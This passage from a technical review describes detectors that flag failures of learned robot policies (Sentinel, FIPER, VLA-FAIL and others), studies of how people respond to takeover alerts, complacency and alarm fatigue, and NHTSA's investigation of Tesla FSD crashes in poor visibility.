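Agia calibrated the threshold on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for the real one. He first removed runs in which the policy succeeded but behaved unacceptably, for example with jittery movements, because the detector would otherwise treat that behaviour as normal.

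To detect stalled behaviour, a vision-language model receives a video of the run so far and a prompt with the task description, elapsed time and time limit. The model writes questions about what the robot and objects have done, answers them, and concludes with "ok" or "failure". This method requires no recorded failures, but GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. The method also depends on the movement shown in the video. GPT-4o flagged every successful box run as a failure when given only the current image, compared with 9% when given the video.

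The table gives the percentage of failures detected, followed by the percentage of successful runs with a false alarm. Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector does.

| Task | Plan comparison | Vision-language model | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box, mainly erratic failures (simulated) | 99 / 6 | 77 / 9 | 100 / 13 |
| Close a box, mainly stalled failures (simulated) | 65 / 3 | 88 / 11 | 96 / 14 |
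| Cover an object with a cloth, mainly stalled failures (simulated) | 12 / 7 | 79 / 16 | 82 / 20 |
| Push a chair under a table (real) | 80 / 10 | 90 / 0 | 100 / 10 |

The vision-language model helps most when failures are smooth. In the cloth task, the policy typically lets go of the cloth too early while its successive plans remain consistent. Where failures were mostly erratic, the model raised detection by one percentage point and doubled the false alarms. Agia improved the cloth result by giving the model three different prompts and taking a majority vote, which brought Sentinel to 88% detection and 11% false alarms.

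Agia's results also depended on which vision-language model he used. GPT-4o did well on the box task but flagged 95% of successful cloth runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced the cloth results in the table, flagged 65% of successful runs in the first box test. Both models date from 2024, and he expects newer ones to perform better and differ less. Still, anyone who replaces the model in such a monitor needs to measure the monitor's false alarm rate again.

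The chair test included only ten failures and ten successes. The detector caught all ten failures and raised a false alarm on one success, but with so few trials, its true detection rate could be about 70% and its true false-alarm rate could be over 40%.

With resized boxes, Sentinel raised its alarm after 14.3 seconds on average, in a task with a 24-second limit. The vision-language model alone took 21 seconds. On the real chair task, Sentinel took 9.6 seconds. These times are measured from the start of the run. Agia did not mark when each failure became unavoidable, so they don't show how much time a fallback would have had. He describes Sentinel as detecting failures while they happen, not predicting them.

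The running total may also make the plan comparison look better than it is. Agia reports that the comparison caught 95% of failures on PushT, with under 5% false alarms. Römer and colleagues tested a version on his published recordings of the task that considered only the most recent steps. It caught 49% of failures, with 7% false alarms. They set the thresholds differently, but the running total probably explains much of the gap, since it keeps growing in long runs and failed runs tend to be long.

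### Predicting failure from observations and plans

Römer and colleagues designed their own method, FIPER, to raise alarms earlier. It requires two warning signs at about the same time: a high score from random network distillation, which indicates unfamiliar observations, and high entropy in the policy's plans, which indicates that the policy has not settled on a way to proceed.

To measure entropy, FIPER samples a batch of plans and divides the space around the gripper into small cells. For each future time step, it finds the share p of sampled positions in each cell and computes

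E = −Σ p log₂ p

It then adds up the results for every time step in the plan. If half the plans lead to one bottle and half to another, and each group fits in a single cell, the entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the bottles are. If the plans scatter evenly over eight cells, the entropy is 3 bits. Variance would rank these two cases in the opposite order if the bottles were far apart and the eight cells close together.

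FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent steps and raises an alarm when both sums exceed their thresholds. The developers trained the distillation network and set the thresholds on the same successful runs. The table shows results on separate test runs. Alarm time is the average time of the first alarm in the failures FIPER caught, as a percentage of the longest permitted run.

| Task | Test runs | Failures detected (%) | False alarms (%) | Alarm time (%) |
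|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks (simulated) | 400 | 75 | 43 | 32 |
| Stack blocks (simulated) | 800 | 84 | 38 | 28 |
| PushT (simulated) | 300 | 98 | 56 | 32 |
| Fold a rope into a pretzel (real) | 20 | 100 | 30 | 33 |
| Push a chair under a table (real) | 20 | 100 | 7 | 27 |
| Mean of the five tasks | | 91 | 35 | 30 |

In the rope task, the experimenters sometimes turned the rope about its own axis, which changed how it bent but could not be seen in the first camera image. The problem became visible only after the robot had laid down one end and the rope began to spring back. FIPER detected these failures too. Its average alarm on this task came at about the 23rd of at most 70 planning steps.

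Requiring both warning signs greatly reduces false alarms. When Römer and colleagues let either sign trigger the alarm, with the same kind of threshold, the detector caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs. They suggest an either-sign version with a stricter threshold could suit work near people or expensive equipment. They would favour fewer false alarms in a warehouse where a misplaced item does little harm and someone must check every alarm.

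FIPER's false-alarm rate of 35% is far above the limits of 1% to 10% that the developers set during calibration. FIPER performed best with a threshold that varies over the run, but this type of threshold does not have the conformal guarantee. Most test runs also took place under changed conditions, where the guarantee would not apply to any threshold. The two types of threshold that have the guarantee reduced the false-alarm rate to between 13% and 16%, but with them the detector caught only 59% to 72% of failures.

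The comparison with other methods is also somewhat optimistic because Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type that worked best on the test tasks for every method, including their own. Performance on a new task could be lower. FIPER averaged about 78% accuracy when successes and failures were weighted equally, which they say may be too low for an assembly line.

### Detectors for vision-language-action models

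Researchers developed Sentinel and FIPER with policies that each perform a single task. SAFE, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is for VLA models that perform many tasks. It trains a detector on the features just before the model's final layer, using both successful and failed runs, so the detector can learn to ignore unfamiliar features that don't lead to failure. But someone has to record and label the failures first, and a new kind of failure may produce features unlike any in the training runs.

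The detector in *Progress Probes P²* (2026) reads a VLA model's internal features but needs no failed runs. It estimates how much of the task the robot has completed and raises an alarm when the estimate falls too far behind the normal schedule. It distinguished failures from successes better than SAFE in its developers' tests on a real robot. The developers suspect it misses some failures because the VLA model's features barely change when something goes wrong. A monitor that uses the images directly may catch those failures.

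*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) combines two detectors that also need no failed runs. The first computes the Mahalanobis distance of the VLA model's final-layer features from those of its fine-tuning data. The second is a form of Sentinel's plan comparison that needs less computation. It compares a single new plan with the part of the previous plan that the robot has not yet carried out, then divides the difference by the range of the planned movement, so a given mismatch counts for more when the robot is moving slowly and precisely. The system then averages the result over time, since a robot may change its plan once for a good reason.

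These detectors were tested on six real tasks with two VLA models, X-VLA and π₀.₅, in about 80 runs per policy. The accuracy measure combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of failures caught, over all possible thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of runs that fail.

| Task | X-VLA: features | X-VLA: plans | X-VLA: both | π₀.₅: features | π₀.₅: plans | π₀.₅: both |
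|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Stack T | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mixer | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination is reliable across tasks. The accuracy results in the table give this limited support, since the combination beat the plan comparison in four of the 12 cases, lost in five and tied in three. Its advantage is clearer when detection speed also counts, because the feature distance often rises before the robot moves erratically. The feature distance was also better at catching policies that repeated the same failed action.

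The same detector often scored much lower with π₀.₅ than with X-VLA. Some of the difference may come from how often each policy failed, which affects the measure. But failure rates are unlikely to fully explain the results for Sentinel's plan comparison. On the simulated *LIBERO-Plus* tasks, it averaged 1.00 with X-VLA and 0.45 with π₀.₅, while on the real drawer task it scored 0.18 with X-VLA and 0.72 with π₀.₅. A supplier's test of a detector on one policy is therefore weak evidence of how the detector will perform on another.

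The choice of unfamiliarity measure seems to matter less. Seligmann and colleagues kept the same features but replaced the Mahalanobis distance with FAIL-Detect's score and, separately, with random network distillation. Neither did better on average on their measure of early, accurate detection, and both required extra training.

The comparison methods sampled 32 plans at every step, which was too slow for live control of these VLA models, so the experimenters applied those methods to recordings. Their own system added 3 milliseconds to X-VLA's 136 and 1 millisecond to π₀.₅'s 77. Delays in control also matter for safety, because they can themselves push the robot into unfamiliar states.

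The feature distance has a practical drawback for anyone who downloads a policy, because it requires the fine-tuning data. A supplier who didn't want to release the data could instead publish the averages and covariance matrices that the detector computes from it.

Seligmann and colleagues say that their system can miss a policy that confidently ignores its instruction or stops, because the policy's features and plans look normal. They suggest adding a vision-language model to check whether the robot is doing the requested task. They also warn against relying on their alarms alone for safety around people.

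### Benchmarks for reinforcement-learning agents

In simulation, researchers can introduce a fault at an exact moment and measure how long the detector takes to respond. According to *DEEDEE* (2025), early benchmarks for reinforcement-learning agents changed gravity, simulated wind, switched off sensors or added random noise to what the agent observed. In many of these tests, the noise at one step was unrelated to the noise at the next, whereas real disturbances often persist. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced noise that carries over from step to step and found that leading detectors failed to recognise it, despite their good results on the older benchmarks.

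Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander, a simple game in which an agent lands a spacecraft. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal episodes, then tested them on 20 episodes of each fault. Each fault began at step 166 of a 500-step episode.

One detector used an ensemble, a group of models trained on slightly different samples of the data to predict the next state. Its score is the variance of their predictions, which should be high where the data are sparse. In the LunarLander test, the ensemble had an average AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. Running several models takes more computing power, so Agia did not test ensembles of diffusion policies.

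Another detector used a learned dynamics model, which also predicts the next state but scores its own prediction error. Several networks each make many random predictions ŝ of the next state s′, and the score is the error of the closest one:

score = min ‖s′ − ŝ‖²

The score is high only if none of the predictions comes near what happened. This detector had the best average AUROC, 0.87. It suits agents that receive a few exact measurements. Seligmann and colleagues consider such predictions computationally demanding and noisy for camera images.

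No detector was best for every fault. For seven of the nine faults, the table shows the most accurate detector and its average delay before an alarm. An episode without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, the whole remaining time.

| Fault | Most accurate detector | AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the sensors | Statistics of recent steps | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density of normal states | 0.997 | 0 |
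| Engine command sticks | Density of normal states | 0.919 | 45 |
| Every movement becomes larger | Dynamics model | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movements gradually become larger | Dynamics model | 0.869 | 326 |
| Sensor readings arrive late | Dynamics model | 0.697 | 323 |
| Movements become larger after one command only | Dynamics model | 0.636 | 334 |

Late readings are hard to detect because each one is a normal state. Small faults are also hard to detect. The dynamics model's AUROC was 0.61 when movements became only slightly larger, compared with 0.93 for the largest change tested.

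AUROC is not enough to choose a detector, because it does not measure delay. The dynamics model ranked faulty steps above normal ones fairly well, but its threshold was the highest score from normal validation data, and its scores seldom exceeded that. For the abrupt change in movement, a detector based on statistics of recent steps had almost as high an AUROC, at 0.90, and raised the alarm after 27 steps, while the dynamics model took 297.

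Mittag and colleagues also found that comparing a detector's scores before and after a fault can make a poor detector look excellent. Some scores rise towards the end of every episode, so if a fault begins partway through, they will be higher after it even if the fault has no effect on them. One detector, which measured how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had an AUROC of 0.90 in this comparison, and still 0.81 when the researchers made the same comparison in episodes without any fault. When they instead compared faulty episodes with normal ones at the same time steps, its AUROC fell to 0.54.

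The detectors may rank differently on a robot, since the experiment used one policy in one game with only eight sensor readings. To test sensor faults, the researchers changed the readings after the episode had ended, so the agent never acted on the false readings. A deployed agent would react to them, and its mistakes could make the fault easier to notice.

### What happens after the alarm

The studies of Sentinel, FIPER and *VLA-FAIL* measure whether alarms are correct, but none reports whether the robot completed more tasks with a detector than without one. The Sentinel study scored recorded runs, and the FIPER study did not test a fallback. *VLA-FAIL* leaves recovery, such as handing control to a human operator, to future work.

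The detectors' error rates allow a rough calculation. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, and the robot stops at every alarm. With FIPER's average rates, it would stop in about 36 of the 40 runs that would have failed and about 21 of the 60 that would have succeeded. It would complete only 39 tasks, although it might cause much less damage. To bring the total back to 60, the fallback would have to complete 21 of the 57 interrupted tasks, or about 37%. With Sentinel's rates on the chair task, the fallback would have to complete only 6 of 46, or 13%.

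Whether a fallback can finish the task depends on why the policy failed. Starting again may work if the gripper slipped by chance. It is unlikely to help if the policy reaches for where the object was in training, because the second attempt will probably go to the same place. A person could finish the task, but would also have to handle every false alarm.

Calling a person can improve the policy over time, because the person's corrections become new training data. In some versions of DAgger, the robot requests a demonstration when the members of an ensemble disagree or when a diffusion policy reconstructs its own actions poorly. A false alarm then takes up the expert's time but still yields a usable demonstration. To find out whether any of these responses is worthwhile, researchers would need to run the same policy with and without the detector and its fallback, and count completed tasks,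 damage and hours of human help.

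## Experiments on how people respond to warnings

When the fallback is a person, that person must notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and act before the harm occurs. Most evidence on whether people can do this comes from cars that steer themselves and alert the driver to take control as they approach a limit. Researchers call this alert a takeover request. The time budget is the interval between the request and the moment the car reaches its limit or the hazard.

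*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 82 metres in that time. If it alerted its driver two seconds, or 60 metres, before it would hit a stopped lorry, it would hit the lorry before the average driver took over. Stopping takes a further 56 metres, even with hard braking at 8 m/s², so the average driver would need the alert at least 138 metres, or 4.6 seconds, before the lorry.

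### How long drivers take

Researchers measure response time from the alert, but they choose different end points, such as when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and preferred to end the measurement at the driver's first deliberate input. Studies usually detect this input as a turn of the steering wheel by more than two degrees or a press of the brake pedal past 10%.

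Zhang and colleagues collected average takeover times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Participants who had to brake for a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds in one experiment, while participants who saw a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds in another. Much of this difference arises because drivers with time to spare may choose to check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. Takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency.

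An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. In one study that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers who had been reading took over in 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. Takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. If the times in this study followed a log-normal curve, a common distribution with such a tail, one driver in 20 would take seven seconds or more. Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds to take over. The situation in this study wasn't urgent, so some of the slow drivers could probably have reacted sooner.

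A fast response can still be a poor one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates shorter takeover times with harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. Drivers may also act before they understand the scene. One road study found that drivers needed at least 15 seconds to return to their normal pattern of looking at the road. A car at 30 metres per second travels 450 metres in that time.

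Studies that recommend a time budget suggest 5 to 15 seconds. From ten of them, Liang and colleagues calculated that the recommended budget left an average of 6 seconds after a typical takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers about 260 metres in those 8.65 seconds. If the request comes even earlier, a driver who sees no hazard may take it for a false alarm.

Responses in the warehouse may take longer than these times. A driver already sits at the controls, but a worker ten metres from the robot arm needs about seven seconds just to walk to it.

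### Second tasks and types of alert

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which keeps most other factors equal. A positive number in the table means a slower takeover.

| Change | Effect on takeover time (s) | Effect on distance at 30 m/s (m) | Only four or five studies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 | +41 | No |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 | +40 | No |
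| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 | +9 | No |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 | −30 | No |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 | −17 | No |
| Eyes closed instead of alert | +1.19 | +36 | Yes |
| Sound instead of a visual alert alone | −1.41 | −42 | Yes |
| Vibration instead of a visual alert alone | −1.41 | −42 | Yes |

Drivers take much longer to retake control when they are using a handheld device than when they are watching a screen, partly because moving their arms back to the wheel can take longer than perceiving and understanding the alert. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, likewise found that tasks combining sight, thought and hand movement delayed drivers more than tasks involving only sight and thought.

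The kind of task also affects how quickly people respond. In *Non-driving related tasks effects on takeover and manual driving*, participants rode on real roads in a Wizard-of-Oz car, which seems automated but is driven by a hidden person. They took longer to respond after watching a documentary or summarising a text than after playing Tetris, although Tetris also occupies the eyes and hands.

The gain from sound or vibration may be smaller than the table suggests. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual alert, 2.23 to a sound and 2.18 to a vibration. Combining a visual alert with vibration cut the time to 1.88 seconds, and adding sound did not reduce it further. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), a meta-analysis of 19 studies, also found that vibration generally works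 better than visual alerts, especially when the driver is looking at something else, and that combined alerts can work even better. Drivers often responded faster to vibration at the hands than to vibration in the seat.

The meta-analyses disagree about urgency and traffic. Zhang and colleagues associate urgency with faster takeovers and surrounding traffic with slower ones, while the review of 51 studies reports the reverse for both. Comparisons between studies can mislead because an experiment with heavy traffic may also differ in its alerts, roads and instructions. Experiments that varied traffic directly deserve more weight on its effect. In one, drivers with no second task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

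### Long automated stretches

Many experiments last only minutes, but a driver or machine operator may wait hours for an alert. In *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance*, 30 people watched films in a moving simulator during automated drives of ten minutes, one hour and another ten minutes. They took back control less well after the one-hour drive.

Boredom makes the problem worse. In *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue, physiological activity*, Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave simulator participants a 50-minute automated drive with nothing else to do. Eighty percent showed signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake.

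Pan, Logan and colleagues reviewed 29 studies in *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving* and found that giving drivers a second task reduced drowsiness but led to slower braking and narrower safety margins. Voice assistants and scheduled periods of manual driving helped with both alertness and takeovers. The review notes a lack of tests on real roads.

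Takeover times on real roads may well differ from those in simulators. Across 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' studies, which mostly used simulators. But the manufacturers' drivers were testing the cars and were presumably watching for trouble, which customers may not do.

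### Complacency

A takeover request helps only if the system detects its own problem. When a detector misses a failure, the person has to notice it without an alarm. Complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system too little because it seems to be working.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested this with 24 adults in a simplified flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a program watched four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and the program corrected most of them. When it did not correct a fault, its green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key.

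For half the participants, the program caught the same number of faults in every block, 14 for some and nine for others. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels. Participants with the changing program soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those with the constant program caught far fewer. The difference was significant in every block after the first. When the program stopped working for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

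Surprisingly, it made no difference whether the constant program caught nine faults or 14. Unchanging performance seems to have reduced monitoring more than high reliability did, at least within this range. The participants also had two other tasks, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

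Parasuraman and colleagues' program failed at least twice every ten minutes, whereas a commercial system may go weeks without failing. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that people can't sustain efficient attention for hours, and that operators of extremely reliable systems underestimate the chance of an error. Part of the benefit of a more reliable policy can therefore be lost because users catch fewer of its failures. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of tasks and its user catches 80% of the failures, so that 2 in 1,000 tasks go wrong. If an improved policy fails in 0.1% of tasks but its user catches only 10% of the failures, 0.9 in 1,000 go wrong, which is only about a twofold improvement even though the policy fails a tenth as often.

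### How drivers adapt over a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, observed drivers using partial automation in two studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Partial automation steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes both studies.

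In one study, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation on than when driving manually. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the last two weeks. The third did not, but its members were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The groups used different software and were recruited differently, so it is unclear whether updated attention reminders made the difference.

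The other study followed 14 people with no experience of partial automation as they drove a Tesla for a month. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, describe how its alerts escalated. When the car detected no turning force on the wheel, it showed a small grey icon, a short text and a flashing blue light. If the driver didn't respond, it added one tone, then two, and finally a continuous tone while it slowed down and disabled the automated steering for the rest of the trip. (Tesla later changed its alerts as part of a recall.)

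The drivers received 3,858 alerts in about 12,000 miles, or roughly one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. Between the first and fourth weeks, initial alerts per mile rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. The drivers also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the alerts, because they had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car warned them. The drop in escalations alone therefore doesn't show that the warnings were working better.

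Averages hide large differences between people here too. The system reached the point of disabling itself 16 times, 12 of them with the same driver. Ignorance does not explain the group's behaviour, since every participant had received 90 minutes of training, including an hour on the road.

These results do not show how many crashes the alerts prevented or allowed, because crashes would be too rare to count among so few drivers. IIHS acknowledges that the safety effect of many short lapses is hard to measure. A month is also too short to show what happens after a year of uneventful driving. The participants knew cameras were filming them, so drivers in their own cars may behave worse.

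### Alarm fatigue

About half of the Tesla alerts occurred when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. The alert is a false alarm to such a driver. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly or less often after many alarms that required no action.

In experiments that Bliss, Gilson and Deaton published in 1995, people performed a demanding task while alarms of differing reliability sounded. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter of all alarms. Responding at that rate saves effort, but participants ignore most of the real alarms because they can't tell which ones are real.

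In a 2014 study, Drew and colleagues recorded more than 2.5 million monitor alarms in five intensive care units over 31 days. Of the more than 12,000 irregular-heartbeat alarms they checked, 89% were false. In 2015, Bonafide and colleagues used video recordings from a children's hospital to show that nurses responded more slowly when they had been exposed to a larger number of unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. The researchers observed the nurses without controlling the number of alarms, so busy periods might explain part of the delay.

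A robot's operator could face a similar ratio when danger is rare. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce alarm fatigue, but long periods without alarms could encourage complacency. An engineer who chooses a threshold from recordings alone misses both effects, because the recordings don't show how users change their behaviour in response to the alarm rate.

### Manuals, names and confidence displays

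A written warning can work only if people see it and read it. Over seven years, Blackler and colleagues surveyed 170 people about household and personal products, and they reported in 2016 that most did not read the manuals. Younger and more educated people were less likely to read them. Someone who installs an industrial robot may be more careful, but the worker who later stands beside it may never see the manual.

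Even users who read a warning may forget it. In 2013 Beggiato and Krems published an experiment in which 51 people drove a simulator with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Participants received a correct, an incomplete or an incorrect description of the system, then drove three times over six weeks. As they gained experience, their understanding moved closer to how the system actually behaved, but they tended to forget problems they had read about and never encountered. Users can't learn about rare failures from experience, so a single warning at the time of purchase is a poor way to prepare them for such failures.

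A product's name gives users information even if they read nothing else. Teoh (2020) surveyed about 2,000 US drivers and found that 48% of those asked about a system called "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33% or fewer for each of four competing systems' names. The survey measured beliefs rather than driving behavior, and respondents may already have had opinions about Tesla. Mueller and colleagues suggest that names, advertising and the car's evident ability to steer may lead some drivers to expect it to drive itself.

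Users don't have to remember an earlier warning if a display shows the system's current confidence. McGuirl and Sarter tested such a display in a 2006 study of 30 pilots. The pilots flew a simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft and was sometimes wrong. Those who saw the aid's confidence continually updated stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more willing to reverse an action that wasn't working.

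Confidence displays can also encourage users to look away. Helldin and colleagues found in 2013 that simulator drivers who saw how uncertain the automation was took control faster when necessary, but spent less time watching the road. This is sensible if the display is accurate. But if the policy is confident and wrong, as when it reaches for an object that someone has removed, the display would reassure users when they should be watching. Neither experiment used a learned robot policy or an OOD alert, so it is uncertain how robot operators would respond to such displays.

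### The case for relying on an attentive user

Some people think monitoring by an attentive user is enough, and attribute the failures above to poor design or misuse. They can point to experiments in which people did stay attentive. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) put eight professional driving assessors in a Wizard-of-Oz car in real traffic jams for *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* Although the assessors were free to look away from the road, they generally kept watching it, stayed physically ready and anticipated problems. In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, the participants who monitored the changing program also caught most of its failures.

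Good design can make such behaviour more likely. Mueller and colleagues conclude from the Tesla study that robust safeguards could help drivers form safer habits, since drivers adapted so readily to the existing ones. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), drivers used to automation that lets them share the steering were more inclined to act in difficult situations than drivers used to automation that switches off when they try. Pan and colleagues found that drivers took over better when they were given a road-monitoring task. The evidence of harm from partial automation is also inconsistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on its human factors as mixed.

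This evidence supports the narrower claim that people can monitor well for a limited time when the task or the design keeps them involved. The participants in Bazilinskyy and colleagues' study train driving examiners for a living, rode only briefly and had to think aloud, which may have kept them alert. A monitor who catches 80% of silent failures still misses one in five. Existing products also often check attention poorly. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, none of 14 systems met all the requirements for driver monitoring, and *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that drivers can fool steering sensors by placing an object on the wheel. A supplier who relies on attentive users therefore can't just instruct them to pay attention, and needs evidence that the product keeps ordinary users attentive and for how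 long.

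## Investigations and recalls of self-driving cars

Regulators' files are the best public record of how trained policies behave in difficult conditions outside experiments. The most complete files concern two American companies, Tesla and Waymo. Tesla sells cars with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a partial automation system that the driver must supervise. Waymo, a unit of Alphabet, owns a fleet of robotaxis that carry passengers without a human driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has investigated both companies.

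The files rarely establish that distribution shift caused a failure. An investigator would need to show that the training data seldom included the conditions in which the policy failed, and neither company publishes its training data. A crash in fog may have happened because the policy was trained on little fog, or because the fog hid a car from the cameras. In the second case, more training on fog could teach the policy to slow down, but it would not make the car visible.

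### Nine crashes in poor visibility

FSD relies entirely on cameras to see the road. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021. It then introduced a "degradation detection system", which should alert the driver when it detects that something such as glare, fog or dust is impairing the cameras. Tesla installed it on new cars and sent it to existing ones as a software update.

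NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes, and the count later rose to nine, one of them fatal. Seven of the nine appear in crash reports that companies must file under a federal rule called the Standing General Order. The agency's summary lists no complaints from owners.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency found additional crashes in Tesla's answers, and in those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Drivers need almost three seconds on average to take over, so an alert that late is of little use.

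The detector has to react to the fog itself rather than wait for an obstacle to appear. At motorway speed, fog may hide a stopped lorry until it is too close for the average driver to take over and brake. If the detector alerts the driver when the car enters the fog, the driver can slow down before the lorry is in view.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detector the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it installed.

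Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the problem of glare. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. A remedy for glare would not necessarily help in fog or dust, which block or scatter light before it reaches the camera.

Distribution shift is a plausible factor in these crashes, but its role is not established. Fog and glare change the images a policy receives, as altered lighting and noise did in the experiments. But NHTSA describes such conditions as relatively common in driving, so Tesla's training data may contain many examples. Removing radar would also have created a shift for any software that still relied on radar data, but Tesla may have retrained all such software.

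In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, its last investigative stage before it seeks a recall or closes the case. The investigation covers 3,203,754 cars, up from 2.4 million (NHTSA, 2026). It now focuses on whether the detector alerts drivers early enough to respond.

### What the regulator expects a supplier to know

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with 24 groups of questions. The letter is useful beyond this case because it is in effect a list of what a regulator expects the supplier of a policy and detector to know. The table summarises the main technical and human questions.

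| Subject | What NHTSA asked Tesla to provide |
|---|---|
| Limits | Which visibility conditions weaken FSD, which ones it recognises and which ones it cannot recognise |
| Range | How far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
| Timing | The delays between an obscurity coming into view, its detection, the alert and the handover to the driver |
| Detector's data | The size of the training, validation and test sets, and how many examples show fog, glare or dust |
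| Detector's errors | The threshold, true and false positives, true and false negatives, and the reason for any adjustment |
| Alerts | The trigger, appearance, sound and duration of each alert, and whether the driver can dismiss it |
| Drivers | What Tesla tells owners about FSD's limits, what owners understand, and how quickly they react |
| Crashes | The alerts before each crash, and the time from the last alert to the impact |

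NHTSA asks about the training sets for two versions of the detector, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, which implies that both are trained classifiers. If so, the detector can have the same weakness as the policy, since a kind of dust missing from its training data may not trigger it. NHTSA also requests ten randomly selected examples of each condition that triggers the detector. The random selection prevents Tesla from submitting only the clearest images.

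Complete answers about the detector's training data would show how much fog it included, but they would not settle whether distribution shift caused the crashes, because the driving policy may have had a different training set.

The hardest question for a supplier to answer fully is which conditions its system cannot recognise. Tesla can list the blind spots it has found in crashes and tests, but no such list is complete, because no detector catches every possible change. A supplier that cannot name any blind spots has probably not looked very hard for them.

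NHTSA also asks how Tesla's updates since April 2023 reduced false detections of poor visibility, and the needless braking they caused, and how this affected missed detections. If Tesla only raised the detection threshold, the system would give fewer false alarms but miss more cases of poor visibility. Customers notice needless braking, but they may never learn of a missed detection that did no harm, so their feedback could push a supplier towards a threshold that is too high.

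Tesla often uses "regressions" as a measure of performance in its internal documents. NHTSA asks for Tesla's definition, any changes to it, and comparisons between software versions or configurations. It also asks for tests in poor visibility from before and after Tesla switched to cameras alone. Comparing those tests would come closer to a controlled experiment on the loss of radar than the crash reports do.

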